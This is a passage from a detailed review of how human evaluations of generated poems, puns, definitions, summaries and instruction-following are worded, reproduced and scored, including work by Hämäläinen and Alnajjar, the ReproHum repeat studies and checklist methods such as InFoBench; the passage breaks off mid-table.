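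The readers considered the texts poems 81.5% of the time, the same figure as for an earlier Finnish generator. Both programs replaced words in human poems, so the original poets probably deserve some of the credit. Average ratings ranged from 2.77 for liking to 3.60 for mental images. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar later wrote that questions like these, which don't measure what the developers modelled, can make results look impressive but give little idea of what to improve.

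The developers talked to some of the readers afterwards and found that they had very different criteria for poetry. The harshest judges were those who had guessed that a computer wrote the poems. Those who were surprised to find this out had generally been more generous, and one could hardly believe it.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Czech readers rated how imaginative poems were. Poems they thought were by AI averaged 1.6, and poems they thought were by a person averaged 2.5. The actual author made little difference, with averages of 2.2 for AI and 2.0 for people. Readers may have given a poem a lower rating because they believed a machine wrote it, but they may also have guessed "AI" because the poem seemed unimaginative. Either way, a broad question about imagination partly measures readers' ideas about who wrote the text.

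### Statements that the program could get wrong

In the other study, *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2019), the program generated specific claims about its own poems. It already measured rhyme, metre, meaning and metaphor to choose between versions of a poem. The developers turned these measurements into 13 questions and statements, such as whether the words in italics rhyme, whether two given verses have the same metre, whether a given verse is positive, and whether certain words can be understood metaphorically. Five people read each of 30 poems and could agree, disagree or say they didn't know.

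Some of the claims were false according to the program's analysis. The program picked verses at random for the statements about metre and mood, and if it had found no metaphors in a poem, it named random words. A reader who agreed with every claim would therefore not have made the program look accurate. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar calculated accuracy as the share of poems on which the program's analysis matched the judgement of most readers, leaving out poems on which readers were tied.

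| What the program judged | Match with most readers |
|---|---|
| Which words can be understood metaphorically | 73% |
| Which groups of related words are furthest apart in meaning | 72% |
| Whether a verse is positive | 69% |
| Which groups of related words the poem contains | 60% |
| Which words are concrete | 39% |
| Whether a verse is negative | 28% |

The two figures for groups of related words are much weaker evidence than they look, because readers answered "don't know" about 80% of the time on statements of this kind. Five readers judged each of the 30 poems, so only about 30 of the 150 answers per statement were a yes or a no. That is roughly one per poem, too few for a meaningful majority. Without a "don't know" option, many readers would presumably have guessed, and Hämäläinen and Alnajjar might never have learned that the question was too hard. They later warned that careless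 annotators can use the option to finish quickly, so it may work better in person than on a crowdsourcing site.

The program did so badly on negative verses that it would have matched readers 72% of the time if it had reversed every judgement. It had learned to recognise positive and negative language from English examples, and the developers suspected that poems express negativity differently from other texts. They concluded that they needed a collection of poems labelled for sentiment, a much more definite plan than any they had drawn from the liking scores.

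Some of the low scores had less to do with the program than with the wording of the question. The statement about concrete words listed all of them together, so a reader who doubted a single word had reason to reject the whole list, as with a double-barrelled question. The question about consonance was clear enough and included an example, but readers often disagreed with the program. By the program's rule, "ja" (and) and "jo" (already) show consonance because they have the same consonants in the same positions. The rule is correct, but the readers' answers exposed a weakness in the definition, and the developers decided that a sound pattern also has to be noticeable.

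These figures measure how far readers agreed with the program's description of a poem, not whether the poem was good, which Hämäläinen and Alnajjar say wasn't the main purpose. A stanza can rhyme where the program claims it does and still be bad. To find out which poems people liked, the developers had to ask a broad question. They showed ten people pairs of poems that the genetic algorithm and a neural network had made from the same original, and asked which they preferred. Readers usually chose the network's version, and the algorithm's version didn't win a majority in any pair. Their answers couldn't show why, and the developers left that to future research.

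### Did the concrete wording help?

In 2021 Hämäläinen and Alnajjar presented the poem study as their latest attempt to solve the problems with the title studies. It did give them clearer directions for improving the program, but the wording was only one of many things that had changed:

| | Saudi titles | Food puns | Poems with specific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 100 film titles in English | 280 film titles in English | 30 poems in Finnish |
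| Readers per text | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Setting | Crowdsourcing site | Crowdsourcing site | Printed sheets |
| Answers | Agreement scale | Agreement scale | Agree, disagree or don't know |
| Source of the statements | Definition of creativity | Definition of creativity | The program's own measurements |

Any of these differences could have made the poem results easier to use. None of the studies included the split-ballot experiment needed to isolate the effect of wording, in which one group would be asked whether each title was humorous and the other whether it was humorous because of a particular pun. The studies are case reports by people who were learning about evaluation while developing their programs, and they can suggest an explanation but don't test it.

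The case reports suggest that concreteness may be only part of the explanation. The most useful statements in the title studies, which were about food and Saudi Arabia, concerned things the programs were designed to produce, as did the 13 poem items. Asking whether a film title contains the letter Q would be concrete, but it wouldn't help evaluate these programs. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar similarly warn that even concrete questions are of little use if they concern neither the problem nor the method.

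### The same poems in dialect

A later study came closer to an experiment, although it varied the text rather than the questions. In *Automatic Dialect Adaptation in Finnish and its Effect on Perceived Creativity*, Hämäläinen, Partanen and colleagues (2020) used software to convert ten computer-generated poems from standard Finnish into three dialects. The conversion changed the form of words, so that "minä" (I) might become "mie", but kept the same words in the same order. The researchers expected dialect to make the poems seem more creative, because people wouldn't expect it from a machine.

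The researchers first asked 20 native speakers the same broad questions as in the earlier poem study. Each person read all ten poems, each in a randomly chosen version. Standard Finnish had the highest average on every question, and the dialect furthest from it generally scored lowest. They suspected that people prefer the kind of language they know best. The dialect versions may have seemed especially strange because the software had learned from recordings of people mostly born in the 19th century.

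In a second test, ten other people saw the standard and dialect versions of a poem side by side and decided which of the two they associated with each of six words. This time dialect did better on several of them, including "creative" and "original". Hämäläinen and colleagues asked whether the difference came from what they had asked or how they had asked it, and the 2021 survey describes the two evaluations as contradicting each other. Putting the closest questions next to each other makes the contradiction look smaller:

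| Rated from 1 to 5 | Standard | Dialects | Chosen from a pair | Standard | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical as a poem | 2.85 | 2.50–2.69 | Poem-like | 46% | 50% |
| Good language | 3.51 | 2.58–2.87 | Fluent | 74% | 24% |
| Evokes emotions | 2.94 | 2.67–2.86 | Emotive | 48% | 46% |
| Not asked | | | Original | 40% | 60% |
| Not asked | | | Creative | 32% | 64% |

Standard Finnish did better on language and emotions in both tests. The only reversal is that standard Finnish led on "typical" in the first test, while dialect led on "poem-like" in the second. That lead was four percentage points, or two answers out of 50, since five people judged each of ten pairs. Dialect's large leads were on originality and creativity, which the first test didn't ask about, and a dialect poem can be both less typical and more original. The format may still have mattered, because people who see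 two versions together will almost certainly notice the dialect. But the researchers changed the format and the criteria at the same time, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. They could have separated them by also asking people to rate the creativity of single poems from 1 to 5.

The study gives better evidence that things the developers never meant to test can affect broad ratings. The average rating for evoking mental images was 3.57 in standard Finnish and about 3.27 in each dialect, although the poems described the same things. With fewer than 50 ratings per version, the difference could partly be due to chance. The result for creativity is more striking, because people associated the word with dialect twice as often as with standard Finnish, even though the researchers hadn't designed the conversion software to be creative. In a side-by-side test like this one, a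 developer could have raised a poem generator's creativity score just by changing the spelling.

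## What published evaluations asked, and what happened when they were repeated

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar printed the statements they showed to annotators, so readers can see that "obvious" had two meanings and that several statements made sense only for titles with a pun. Most published evaluations don't give readers enough detail to find such problems. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025. They found that 98% named the qualities that people rated, but only 52% described the guidelines for annotators, and 28% shared the annotation interface as an image or code. About half (52%) gave some reason for choosing those qualities, and 26% cited earlier work in support.

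These figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information and didn't judge whether it was sufficient. A paper only had to describe its instructions to count towards the 52%, so the share of papers that print the exact question is probably lower.

Mei and colleagues ran into a wording problem in their own coding. They wanted a language model to code the papers they had no time to read, and tested it on 125 papers that people had already coded. The model agreed with the people 94% of the time on whether a paper reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval, but only 50% of the time on whether it included the guidelines. The human coders' reference sheet counted a description of the instructions as a yes, while the model's prompt required the full text. That probably explains some of the mismatch, although the model was also given only selected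 sections of each paper. Mei and colleagues didn't use the model's answers to this question. The human coders didn't always agree with the lead authors either. On five training papers, they gave the same answer to 81% of yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, though a summary later in the paper gives 73%.

In an earlier review, Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers from 2019 and 2020 with "generation" in the title, of which 51 included a human evaluation. Only eight of the 51 (16%) reported the actual questions: four in the text, three in a figure and one in both. Mei and colleagues used a looser test, accepting a description of the instructions, so the difference between 16% and their 52% doesn't show that reporting improved in five years.

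When a paper leaves out the wording of its questions, readers can't judge whether the questions were good. These counts don't show that the omissions did any harm, because the unpublished questions may have been as good as the published ones, or better.

Human evaluation is becoming relatively less common as more papers use language models as judges. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details from 14,171 conference papers and analysed 3,334 on text generation. The share with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share with a model judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46%. The number of human evaluations hasn't fallen, because the field has grown quickly. At ACL, the field's leading conference, Mei and colleagues counted human evaluations in 192 of 289 papers on longer texts in 2023 (66%)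 and in 351 of 806 in 2025 (44%). These counts are approximate because they come from an automatic filter, and a fifth of the papers the team then checked by hand didn't qualify.

Only 16% of the 2025 papers in Yang and colleagues' analysis checked a model judge against people. Where researchers made this comparison, the judges matched people reasonably well on overall quality but much less well on specific criteria such as fluency. The models may be bad at judging fluency, or the annotators may not have agreed on what "fluency" meant, which would leave no single human standard for the models to match.

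### Questions without reasons

For their 2021 survey, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar read 23 papers from two 2020 conferences, 12 on computational creativity and 11 on language generation. In 15 papers, the researchers gave no reason for choosing the qualities they asked about. In seven, they gave a reason for at least one of their evaluations. The remaining paper had no questions because its authors relied on reviews of live improvised theatre.

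The reasons varied widely. One paper based its questions on a theory of creativity, another based them on its research questions, and a third chose criteria to match its automatic scores. Three cited earlier research, but Hämäläinen and Alnajjar checked that research and found no reasons there either. Two of these three had taken the familiar broad questions, such as those about typicality, imagery and liking, from a 2012 study by Toivanen and colleagues, who hadn't explained why these were the right questions to ask about a generated poem. One of the two papers presented a generator of poems in the style of Emily Dickinson, and the other was Hämäläinen's own study of poems in dialect.

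This makes Mei and colleagues' 26% look less reassuring, since a citation may lead only to another unexplained choice. Reusing questions still helps researchers compare systems. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar could compare their Finnish poem generator with an earlier one only because both sets of developers had asked the same questions. But reuse also passes on any ambiguity in the wording, and later researchers may be less inclined to question a published questionnaire.

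Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also found that, of the papers they surveyed, only the dialect study included a concrete plan for improving its system based on the human evaluation. They blame questions that had little to do with what the developers had built. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because hardly any of the papers used the kind of question they recommend. Some researchers may also have had plans that they left out of a short conference paper.

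### The Great Misalignment Problem

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar use the term "Great Misalignment Problem" for a mismatch between the problem researchers set out to solve, the method they build and the human evaluation they run. In their example, a poetry generator takes metre and rhyme into account, but its developers ask people how fluent and poetic the poems are. To match the evaluation to the method, they would have to ask about metre and rhyme.

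To see how common the problem was, they searched ACL 2020 for papers whose abstracts mentioned human evaluation or judges. They found 79, put them in random order and took the first ten that had used a human evaluation.

| What Hämäläinen and Alnajjar compared | Papers that matched, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Method and definition of the problem | 3 |
| Human evaluation and definition of the problem | 1 |
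| Human evaluation and method | 2 |
| Human evaluation and general topic of the paper | 4 |

Only one paper matched in every respect. It was unusual because it was a study of attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights some parts of its input more heavily than others, and not an attempt to generate better text.

Ten papers are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The judgements are also hard to check, because Hämäläinen and Alnajjar kept the other nine papers anonymous out of courtesy. Six of the ten never defined their problem, so their evaluations could not have matched a definition, and the "1" in the table partly reflects missing definitions rather than badly chosen questions.

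Concrete wording therefore can't fix an evaluation that doesn't measure what the system was designed to do. If the developers of the metre-and-rhyme program asked whether each poem contained a spelling mistake, annotators would probably agree on nearly every poem, but the program could stop producing rhymes without its score falling.

It is less clear that an evaluation should always match the method. Developers usually add rhyme because they hope people will enjoy the poems more, and they can't find out whether people do by asking only about rhyme. Researchers also have good reason to ask about qualities they didn't model when checking for side effects, such as whether a program that forces lines to rhyme has started to write nonsense. A general-purpose language model may have no modelled feature to ask about, so researchers have to draw the questions from the definition of the problem.

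Hämäläinen and Alnajjar go further and argue that the results of a misaligned evaluation can't be reproduced, because they measure something other than what the developers modelled. This doesn't follow, because annotators could give the same answers to the spelling question year after year, which would make the results reliable but not valid as a test of rhyme.

### One name for several qualities

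When a paper names a quality but doesn't print the question, readers have to guess what the quality means from its name, which is unreliable. In a 2020 review of twenty years of human evaluations, Howcroft and colleagues found that readability was among the qualities that researchers assessed most often, but its definitions varied. Researchers also called it "fluency" and "quality of outputs", among other names.

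The 23 papers on creative text show the same variety on a small scale. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar grouped "originality", "novelty", "surprise" and "unpredictability" together as measures of novelty, with "typicality" as its opposite. They put "fluency", "grammaticality", "syntax" and "quality of language" under correct language. Someone else could reasonably have grouped them differently. For example, a story can surprise readers with a twist that many other stories have used, so surprise and originality may be different qualities. Without the questions, we can't tell which of these names meant the same thing to the evaluators.

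Belz, Mille and Thomson responded with QCET, their taxonomy of standard names and definitions. Researchers can look up the definition that fits what they want to measure and report the standard name. The taxonomy sorts qualities by type, aspect of the text and frame of reference, the same three properties that researchers record in the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Grammaticality, for example, is a type of correctness, concerns the form of a text, and doesn't depend on anything outside it.

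Yang and colleagues ran a large test of an earlier version of QCET, from 2024. They had a language model match the criteria named in the papers they studied to the taxonomy's 111 entries. Where no entry fitted well, they looked for clusters of similar criteria and added six entries as a result. They also needed a separate category for ratings of overall quality. Two people then rated 155 of the matches from 1 (wrong) to 5 (perfect), averaging 4.45 and 4.81. The taxonomy therefore seems to cover most of what researchers say they measure. The matches may not reflect what annotators had in mind, because the model worked only from what the papers reported.

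A shared definition makes a question more concrete, but it leaves some things unspecified. If two laboratories both define humorousness as "how far the text amuses the reader", they know that they are both measuring amusement rather than, say, cleverness. But a reader counts as amused whether they laugh at "missed steak" or at the dig at vegetarians. The definition specifies the quality to rate, but not the reason for the answer, the part of the text, or how amused someone has to be to give a 4.

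The concrete question about the pun has the opposite weakness, since other laboratories cannot compare their results with the answers to it. Researchers who want to compare systems across studies need common definitions more than concrete questions, while developers who want to repair a joke generator need concrete questions more. Both groups could choose a standard definition and then write a specific question that fits it.

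A definition also has no effect on the ratings unless annotators see and apply it. They may never see the definition given in a paper, because the form they filled in can have a different one, as one of the repeat studies below found.

### "How fluent is this definition?"

Reviews can only describe what researchers wrote down. The ReproHum project organises laboratories to repeat evaluations and see whether they get the same results. It asks them to keep as close as possible to the original conditions, and its coordinators write to the original authors for details missing from the paper.

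*ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) repeated an evaluation that August and colleagues published in 2022. Their system defines scientific terms at different levels of difficulty. It generates 100 definitions of a term, and a second program picks one that reads like journalism or like a research article. August and colleagues mainly evaluated difficulty, but they also checked that the definitions were fluent. Two annotators read 300 definitions, which covered 50 terms, each defined by three systems at two levels of difficulty. They answered "How fluent is this definition?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

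Li and colleagues kept the question and the scale but had to change several other things. August and colleagues had trained their annotators, one of whom was an author of the paper, but did not describe the training. Li and colleagues paid a doctoral student and a linguistics researcher to do the annotation and gave them no training. The original instructions for the fluency task were no longer available, so Li and colleagues wrote new examples of fluent and non-fluent definitions. They also moved the task to a different website and left out a question about relevance that had originally appeared alongside the fluency question.

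| | Original | Repeat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues' system | 3.71 | 3.02 | −0.69 |
| GeDi, a rival system | 3.20 | 2.40 | −0.80 |
| DExperts, a rival system | 2.33 | 1.81 | −0.52 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.18 |

Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa, that can also account for how far apart two ratings are. The order of the systems stayed the same, and August and colleagues' system was again significantly more fluent than either of the other two. But its average of 3.02 no longer supported their claim that its definitions were close to "very" fluent.

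August and colleagues designed their method to control difficulty, not fluency, but the comparison still came out the same way when it was repeated. This is a counterexample to the argument that misaligned evaluations can't be reproduced.

To measure how far two sets of results differ, ReproHum uses an adjusted coefficient of variation, written CV\*. It is the standard deviation of the results as a percentage of their mean, with a correction for having very few results. When there are only two, it works out at almost exactly the difference between them divided by their mean. The scores first have to be shifted so that the scale starts at 0, which turns 3.71 and 3.02 into 2.71 and 2.02:

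CV\* ≈ (2.71 − 2.02) / 2.365 ≈ 29%

The figure is 44% for GeDi and 48% for DExperts. DExperts has the worst figure, even though its score changed the least, because its mean is so low. CV\* is therefore a poor guide to which system's texts were the most ambiguous.

One of the new annotators said that the concept of fluency was very ambiguous, and had treated factual accuracy as part of it. August and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, since they had assessed accuracy in a separate task. For example, GeDi defined distributed computing as "a concept that states that data must be shared across computing resources", which reads smoothly enough but is wrong. An annotator who rates only the language might give it a 3 or a 4, while one who also considers the facts might give it a 1 or a 2. A few dozen disagreements like that would lower both the average rating and the agreement between annotators.

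Both annotators also said that stray punctuation marks had kept them from calling some definitions very fluent. Nobody knows whether the original annotators overlooked such marks or penalised them too.

Both studies worded the question identically, so the wording alone can't explain the lower scores. People may have understood it differently. The original annotators had training, and at least one of them knew that accuracy had its own task. They also had a question about relevance on the same page, so they could mark down an irrelevant definition there. The new annotators had only one scale for recording anything they disliked. If that is why scores fell, asking about other qualities alongside a broad question can make it more precise.

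Li and colleagues suspect that the ambiguity of "fluency" played a part, but they can't isolate its effect. The missing training could also explain the lower agreement, and an author may rate their own project's output more kindly than a stranger would. Each study had only two annotators, so one strict person could have produced most of the drop.

The systems' unchanged order is easier to explain. When asked for a simple definition of distributed computing, DExperts produced "An Internet-driven by-computing that portion of different computers from start to finish." That is bad whether an annotator takes "fluent" to mean grammatical, sensible or true. August and colleagues' system described distributed computing as "a type of computing" in which many computers run at the same time in different parts of the world. When one system is better in every respect, annotators can disagree about what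 a question means and still rank the systems correctly, so this was an easier test than comparing systems with different faults. There were also only three systems, so if the scores had been pure noise, the same order would still have come up one time in six.

In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated an evaluation of systems that rewrite a text to change its sentiment. They closely imitated the original conditions but got significantly different results.

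### Readability in a spreadsheet

In 2022, Yao and colleagues published a system that writes question-answer pairs about children's stories to test children's comprehension. They compared its output with that of an older system and with pairs written by people. Five annotators, three experts in language technology and two in education, rated the pairs from 1 to 5 for readability, relevance of the question and relevance of the answer. Each annotator rated about nine pairs for each of 16 story sections, which gave roughly 720 ratings per quality.

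Yao and colleagues' paper defined readability as being "in readable English grammar and words", but the heading in the annotators' spreadsheet was "grammarly correct and clear language", followed by "worst 1 to 5". In *ReproHum #0031-01*, Braun (2025) points out this discrepancy. The heading is also double-barrelled, since a question can be grammatical without being clear. An annotator would have had to decide how to rate "What did he do to him after that?", which has no grammatical fault but could refer to almost anyone in the story. The sheet's only explanation of the scores was that 1 was the worst.

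Two teams have repeated this evaluation. Florescu and colleagues (2024) recruited undergraduates and asked about all three qualities. Braun recruited five experts in language technology and studied only readability. The original instructions had been lost, so Braun gave the experts new ones with the original spreadsheet.

| Average readability, 1 to 5 | Original | Florescu and colleagues | Braun |
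|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

The order is the same in all three studies, and Braun confirmed every claim that Yao and colleagues had made about readability, though one of those claims, that their system scored above 3, is easy to satisfy. The average scores are much less consistent. Braun's annotators gave the human-written pairs a lower score than Florescu and colleagues' undergraduates gave the new system, so someone comparing scores from different studies could easily conclude that the machine writes more readably than people do.

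Braun isn't surprised by this, given how vaguely the spreadsheet defined readability and its scale. He also suggests that ChatGPT had raised people's expectations between the original study and his own. But Florescu and colleagues published their repeat well after ChatGPT appeared, and their scores stayed close to the original ones. Expectations might have risen more among experts than among undergraduates. It may also matter that Braun's annotators rated only readability. With nowhere else to record that an answer was wrong, they might have lowered its readability score, much as one of Li and colleagues' annotators did with fluency. This is a guess, because the two repeats differed in both the annotators and the number of questions.

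Annotators agreed about equally poorly in Yao and colleagues' evaluation and in Braun's repetition of it. Braun's annotators had an alpha of 0.41, and Florescu and colleagues got 0.43 when they recalculated alpha from the original ratings. Yao and colleagues had reported values between 0.73 and 0.79, but neither Braun nor Florescu and colleagues could obtain those values from the same ratings. The vague heading may well have contributed to the low agreement.

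Li and colleagues didn't have the original fluency ratings, so they couldn't check the 0.63 in the same way. The drop from 0.63 to 0.45 is therefore weaker evidence that "fluency" was ambiguous than their annotator's remark about factual accuracy, which shows how one person read the question.

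## Experiments comparing one broad rating with several narrow questions

The repeat studies put the same question to different people, but testing whether narrower questions work better requires asking different questions about the same texts. Several studies have done roughly that, usually by replacing one rating of a whole text with many small judgements about a sentence, a fact or a requirement. These studies come closer to a controlled test of Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's advice than the pair's own case reports did. Narrow isn't quite what Hämäläinen and Alnajjar meant by concrete, though, because a question about a single sentence can still be vague.

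### Four ways of scoring eight answers

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, compared four ways of scoring the same texts. They gave four language models a paragraph from the institute's intranet and the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers kept one of its best answers and one of its worst. Twenty people then judged the eight answers, five using each method.

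Everyone used the same definitions of two main criteria, honesty and comprehensibility, each of which had four narrower criteria under it. Honesty, for example, consisted of correctness, adherence to the source paragraph, relevance and completeness. People who picked the best and worst texts judged only the two main criteria, while the other groups judged all ten.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
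|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each text from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | Llama | Luminous | Mistral |
| Answer yes, no or "I don't know" | GPT-4 | Llama | Luminous | Mistral |
| Choose between two texts | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama | Mistral |
| Pick the best and worst of four | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama | Luminous |

The paper describes Mistral as last under every method, but its scores put Mistral second in the bottom row. GPT-4 was always first, partly because of how the researchers chose the texts. GPT-4's worst answer still made sense, whereas Luminous's worst consisted of the letters A to E. If we count only each model's best answer, Luminous beat GPT-4 under all four methods.

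Popp and colleagues didn't measure agreement, and they accept that five people per method are too few to compare the models. The changes in rank could therefore come from differences between the people as easily as from the methods. Still, the 1-to-5 ratings and the yes/no answers produced the same order, which is interesting because these two methods used the same ten criteria and differed only in their answer scale.

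The yes/no answers also allow a small comparison between honesty, a broad criterion, and its parts. On honesty, Llama received six yeses out of ten and GPT-4 received five. On the four narrower criteria combined, GPT-4 received 27 yeses out of 40 and Llama received 20. The order reversed, although Llama had led on honesty by only one yes.

Interviews suggest why honesty was difficult to judge. Nine of the 20 participants said they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, partly because they would have needed to know what its author intended. The definition also didn't match what most people mean by "honest", since an answer can be incomplete without being dishonest.

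But participants also struggled with the narrower criteria. Even with the definitions, they had trouble telling readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability. Replacing one vague term with four others gives annotators more questions to answer without telling them what to look for.

### From a request to a score

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) built InFoBench, a set of 500 requests for testing whether language models follow instructions. They split each request into requirements that are easier to check. One expert wrote a list of yes/no questions for each request, and another checked that every question was clear and covered only one requirement.

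One request is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Annotators judge each response with eight yes-or-no questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. They answer yes only if the response meets the requirement completely, so a single two-sentence review means a no to the question about length. The score is the number of yeses divided by the number of questions.

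For a whole set of requests, Qin and colleagues divide all the yeses by all the questions:

score = total number of yeses / total number of questions

InFoBench pools the questions from all requests into one score, so requests with longer checklists count for more. If a model passes three out of three questions on one request and four out of eight on another, its score is 7/11, or 0.64. Averaging the two requests' scores, 1.0 and 0.5, would give 0.75. The harder half of InFoBench contains 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so it largely determines a model's total.

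To compare this procedure with a broad rating, three experts judged five models' responses to 50 requests. They first rated each response from 1 (very bad) to 5 (excellent), then went through the checklist. For every pair of responses to the same request, the researchers determined which response each expert had scored higher, or whether the two tied. The experts' agreement on these comparisons, measured by kappa, was 0.284 for the ratings and 0.532 for the checklists.

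The researchers always asked for the broad rating first, because they worried that the checklist would influence it. That was sensible, but the experts had already read the responses when they reached the checklist, so some of the improvement could come from reading them twice.

The experts also still disagreed about many of the yes/no questions. For 30% to 40% of the questions, one of the three experts disagreed with the other two about at least two of the five models' responses. Qin and colleagues give a letter of "around" 250 words and an "appealing" title as examples of unclear requirements. Another checklist asks whether a questionnaire is helpful to hotel guests, which is as open to interpretation as a question about fluency. Even annotators who count reviews in much the same way will have their own ideas of what is helpful.

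Writing 2,250 questions by hand is a lot of work. In TICK, a later checklist method, Cook and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the questions for each request instead.

### When a fatal fault costs one point

InFoBench gives every question the same weight. Suppose someone asks for a cake recipe for ten children, one of whom has a nut allergy, and two models respond:

| Question (invented example) | Recipe A | Recipe B |
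|---|---|---|
| Is it a recipe? | yes | yes |
| Is it for a cake? | yes | yes |
| Does it serve ten? | yes | yes |
| Is it free of nuts? | no | yes |
| Are the quantities in grams? | yes | no |
| Are the steps numbered? | yes | yes |
| Does it give an oven temperature? | yes | yes |
| Does it give a baking time? | yes | yes |
| Is it under 200 words? | yes | no |
| Does it suggest a decoration? | yes | no |
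| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Recipe A wins, although it could put a child in hospital. A person giving one overall rating would probably have noticed the nuts and marked the recipe down heavily. The checklist records the fault, but it lowers the total no more than a missing decoration would.

The first two questions also raise both scores without helping to distinguish the responses, because any competent model will produce a recipe for a cake. Adding ten more questions that both recipes pass would change the scores to 0.95 and 0.85, making the dangerous recipe look almost perfect.

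One remedy is to weight the questions, as researchers do when they mark individual errors in machine translation. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) counts a major error as 5, a minor error as 1 and a minor punctuation error as 0.1. If the nut question counted as 5 and the others as 1, Recipe A would score 9/14, or 0.64, and Recipe B would score 11/14, or 0.79. B wins only if the nut question's weight is more than 3, so the ranking depends on how somebody sets that weight. Setting it brings back some of the judgement that the checklist was meant to remove.

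Another remedy is to fail any response that has certain faults. This suits a requirement about an allergy but would be harsh for most others. If every "no" counted as a failure, both recipes would fail, and the researchers could not tell from the result that one of them was safe.

### Judging long summaries clause by clause

Researchers can also split the text instead of the request. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied the faithfulness of long summaries, meaning whether the original text supports what the summaries state. The 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles and averaged over 200 words.

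In the broad procedure, three annotators gave each summary a single score, out of 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. In the narrow procedure, the researchers split the summaries into short units, usually clauses, and three annotators marked each unit as faithful or not. The summary's score was the share of units marked faithful. The researchers then converted all scores to a 100-point scale and measured how much the annotators' scores for the same summary differed under each procedure.

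| Average standard deviation between annotators | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The annotators' scores were much closer together when they judged clauses, but the ranking of the systems was generally the same.

We would expect averaging alone to produce part of the improvement. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each annotator gets a random 10% of them wrong. Some of the mistakes cancel out, which can't happen with a single rating, and the annotators' total scores have a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. This advantage is real, but it comes from collecting 20 judgements instead of one, and averaging broad ratings from more people would also make them steadier.

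Standard deviations also shrink when scores bunch together, for example because most clauses are obviously fine, but that probably isn't the whole explanation here. Krishna and colleagues calculated how well various automatic scores correlated with the human ones. For the biomedical articles, the average uncertainty in these correlations fell from 0.35 to 0.15 when they used clause judgements, and a narrower range of scores wouldn't by itself cause that drop.

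The procedure takes less work if annotators judge only a random half of the clauses. The ranking of summaries then stayed close to the one from all the clauses, although the spread of the annotators' scores grew by 30% to 40%. Krishna and colleagues weighted every clause equally but acknowledge that some matter more than others. In a summary of a drug trial, for instance, the clause reporting whether the drug worked presumably matters more than the one naming the hospital.

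### Counting facts from a reference summary

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) evaluated how well summaries of news articles and conversations selected important information. They broke an existing reference summary into small facts, which they call atomic content units. For example, "A storm closed the port of Dover on Monday" might become one unit about the closure and another about the day. Crowdworkers then checked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary, and the score was the share of facts found.

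Agreement on these scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. Workers from the same pool agreed much less when they rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.35 when they rated a summary without seeing the article, 0.22 for how well it covered the article's important information, and 0.27 for its similarity to the reference summary.

The procedures also disagreed about which system was best:

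| | Rating without the article | Coverage of the article | Similarity to the reference | Facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |
| Reference summary | 2.85 | 2.94 | | |

GPT-3 fell from first place to last when workers counted facts, but it was also last in the third column, where workers gave a broad rating from 1 to 5. In both of the right-hand columns, workers compared the summaries with the reference summary. That comparison, rather than the narrow questions, moved GPT-3 to the bottom.

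Workers also liked the reference summaries least, so a system could earn a high score for content units by resembling summaries that readers didn't like much. The crowdworkers checked the facts consistently, but their consistency doesn't show whether those were the right facts to look for.

Workers' broad ratings of how well a summary covered the article closely followed the ratings they gave without seeing the article, and both rose with the summary's length. In a check on four workers, a person's coverage ratings correlated at 0.404 with their own ratings without the article, but at only 0.188 with other people's coverage ratings. Workers seem to have rated coverage largely by how much they liked the summary. Asking them to look for specific facts prevented this.

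Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves, which left the crowdworkers less to interpret. The agreement of 0.76 therefore measures how well the crowdworkers agreed on whether a fact was present, but not whether people would divide a summary into the same facts. *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that such units have no systematic definition, so different people put different amounts of information into each one.

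### What else changed along with the question

All three studies measured human agreement under both procedures and found it was higher with the narrow questions. But each study also changed something besides how narrow the questions were.

| Study | Measure | Broad | Narrow | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kappa | 0.28 | 0.53 | Answer scale; the checklist always came second |
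| Krishna and colleagues | Standard deviation (lower is better) | 14.0 | 7.8 | Answer scale; for the stories, the annotators |
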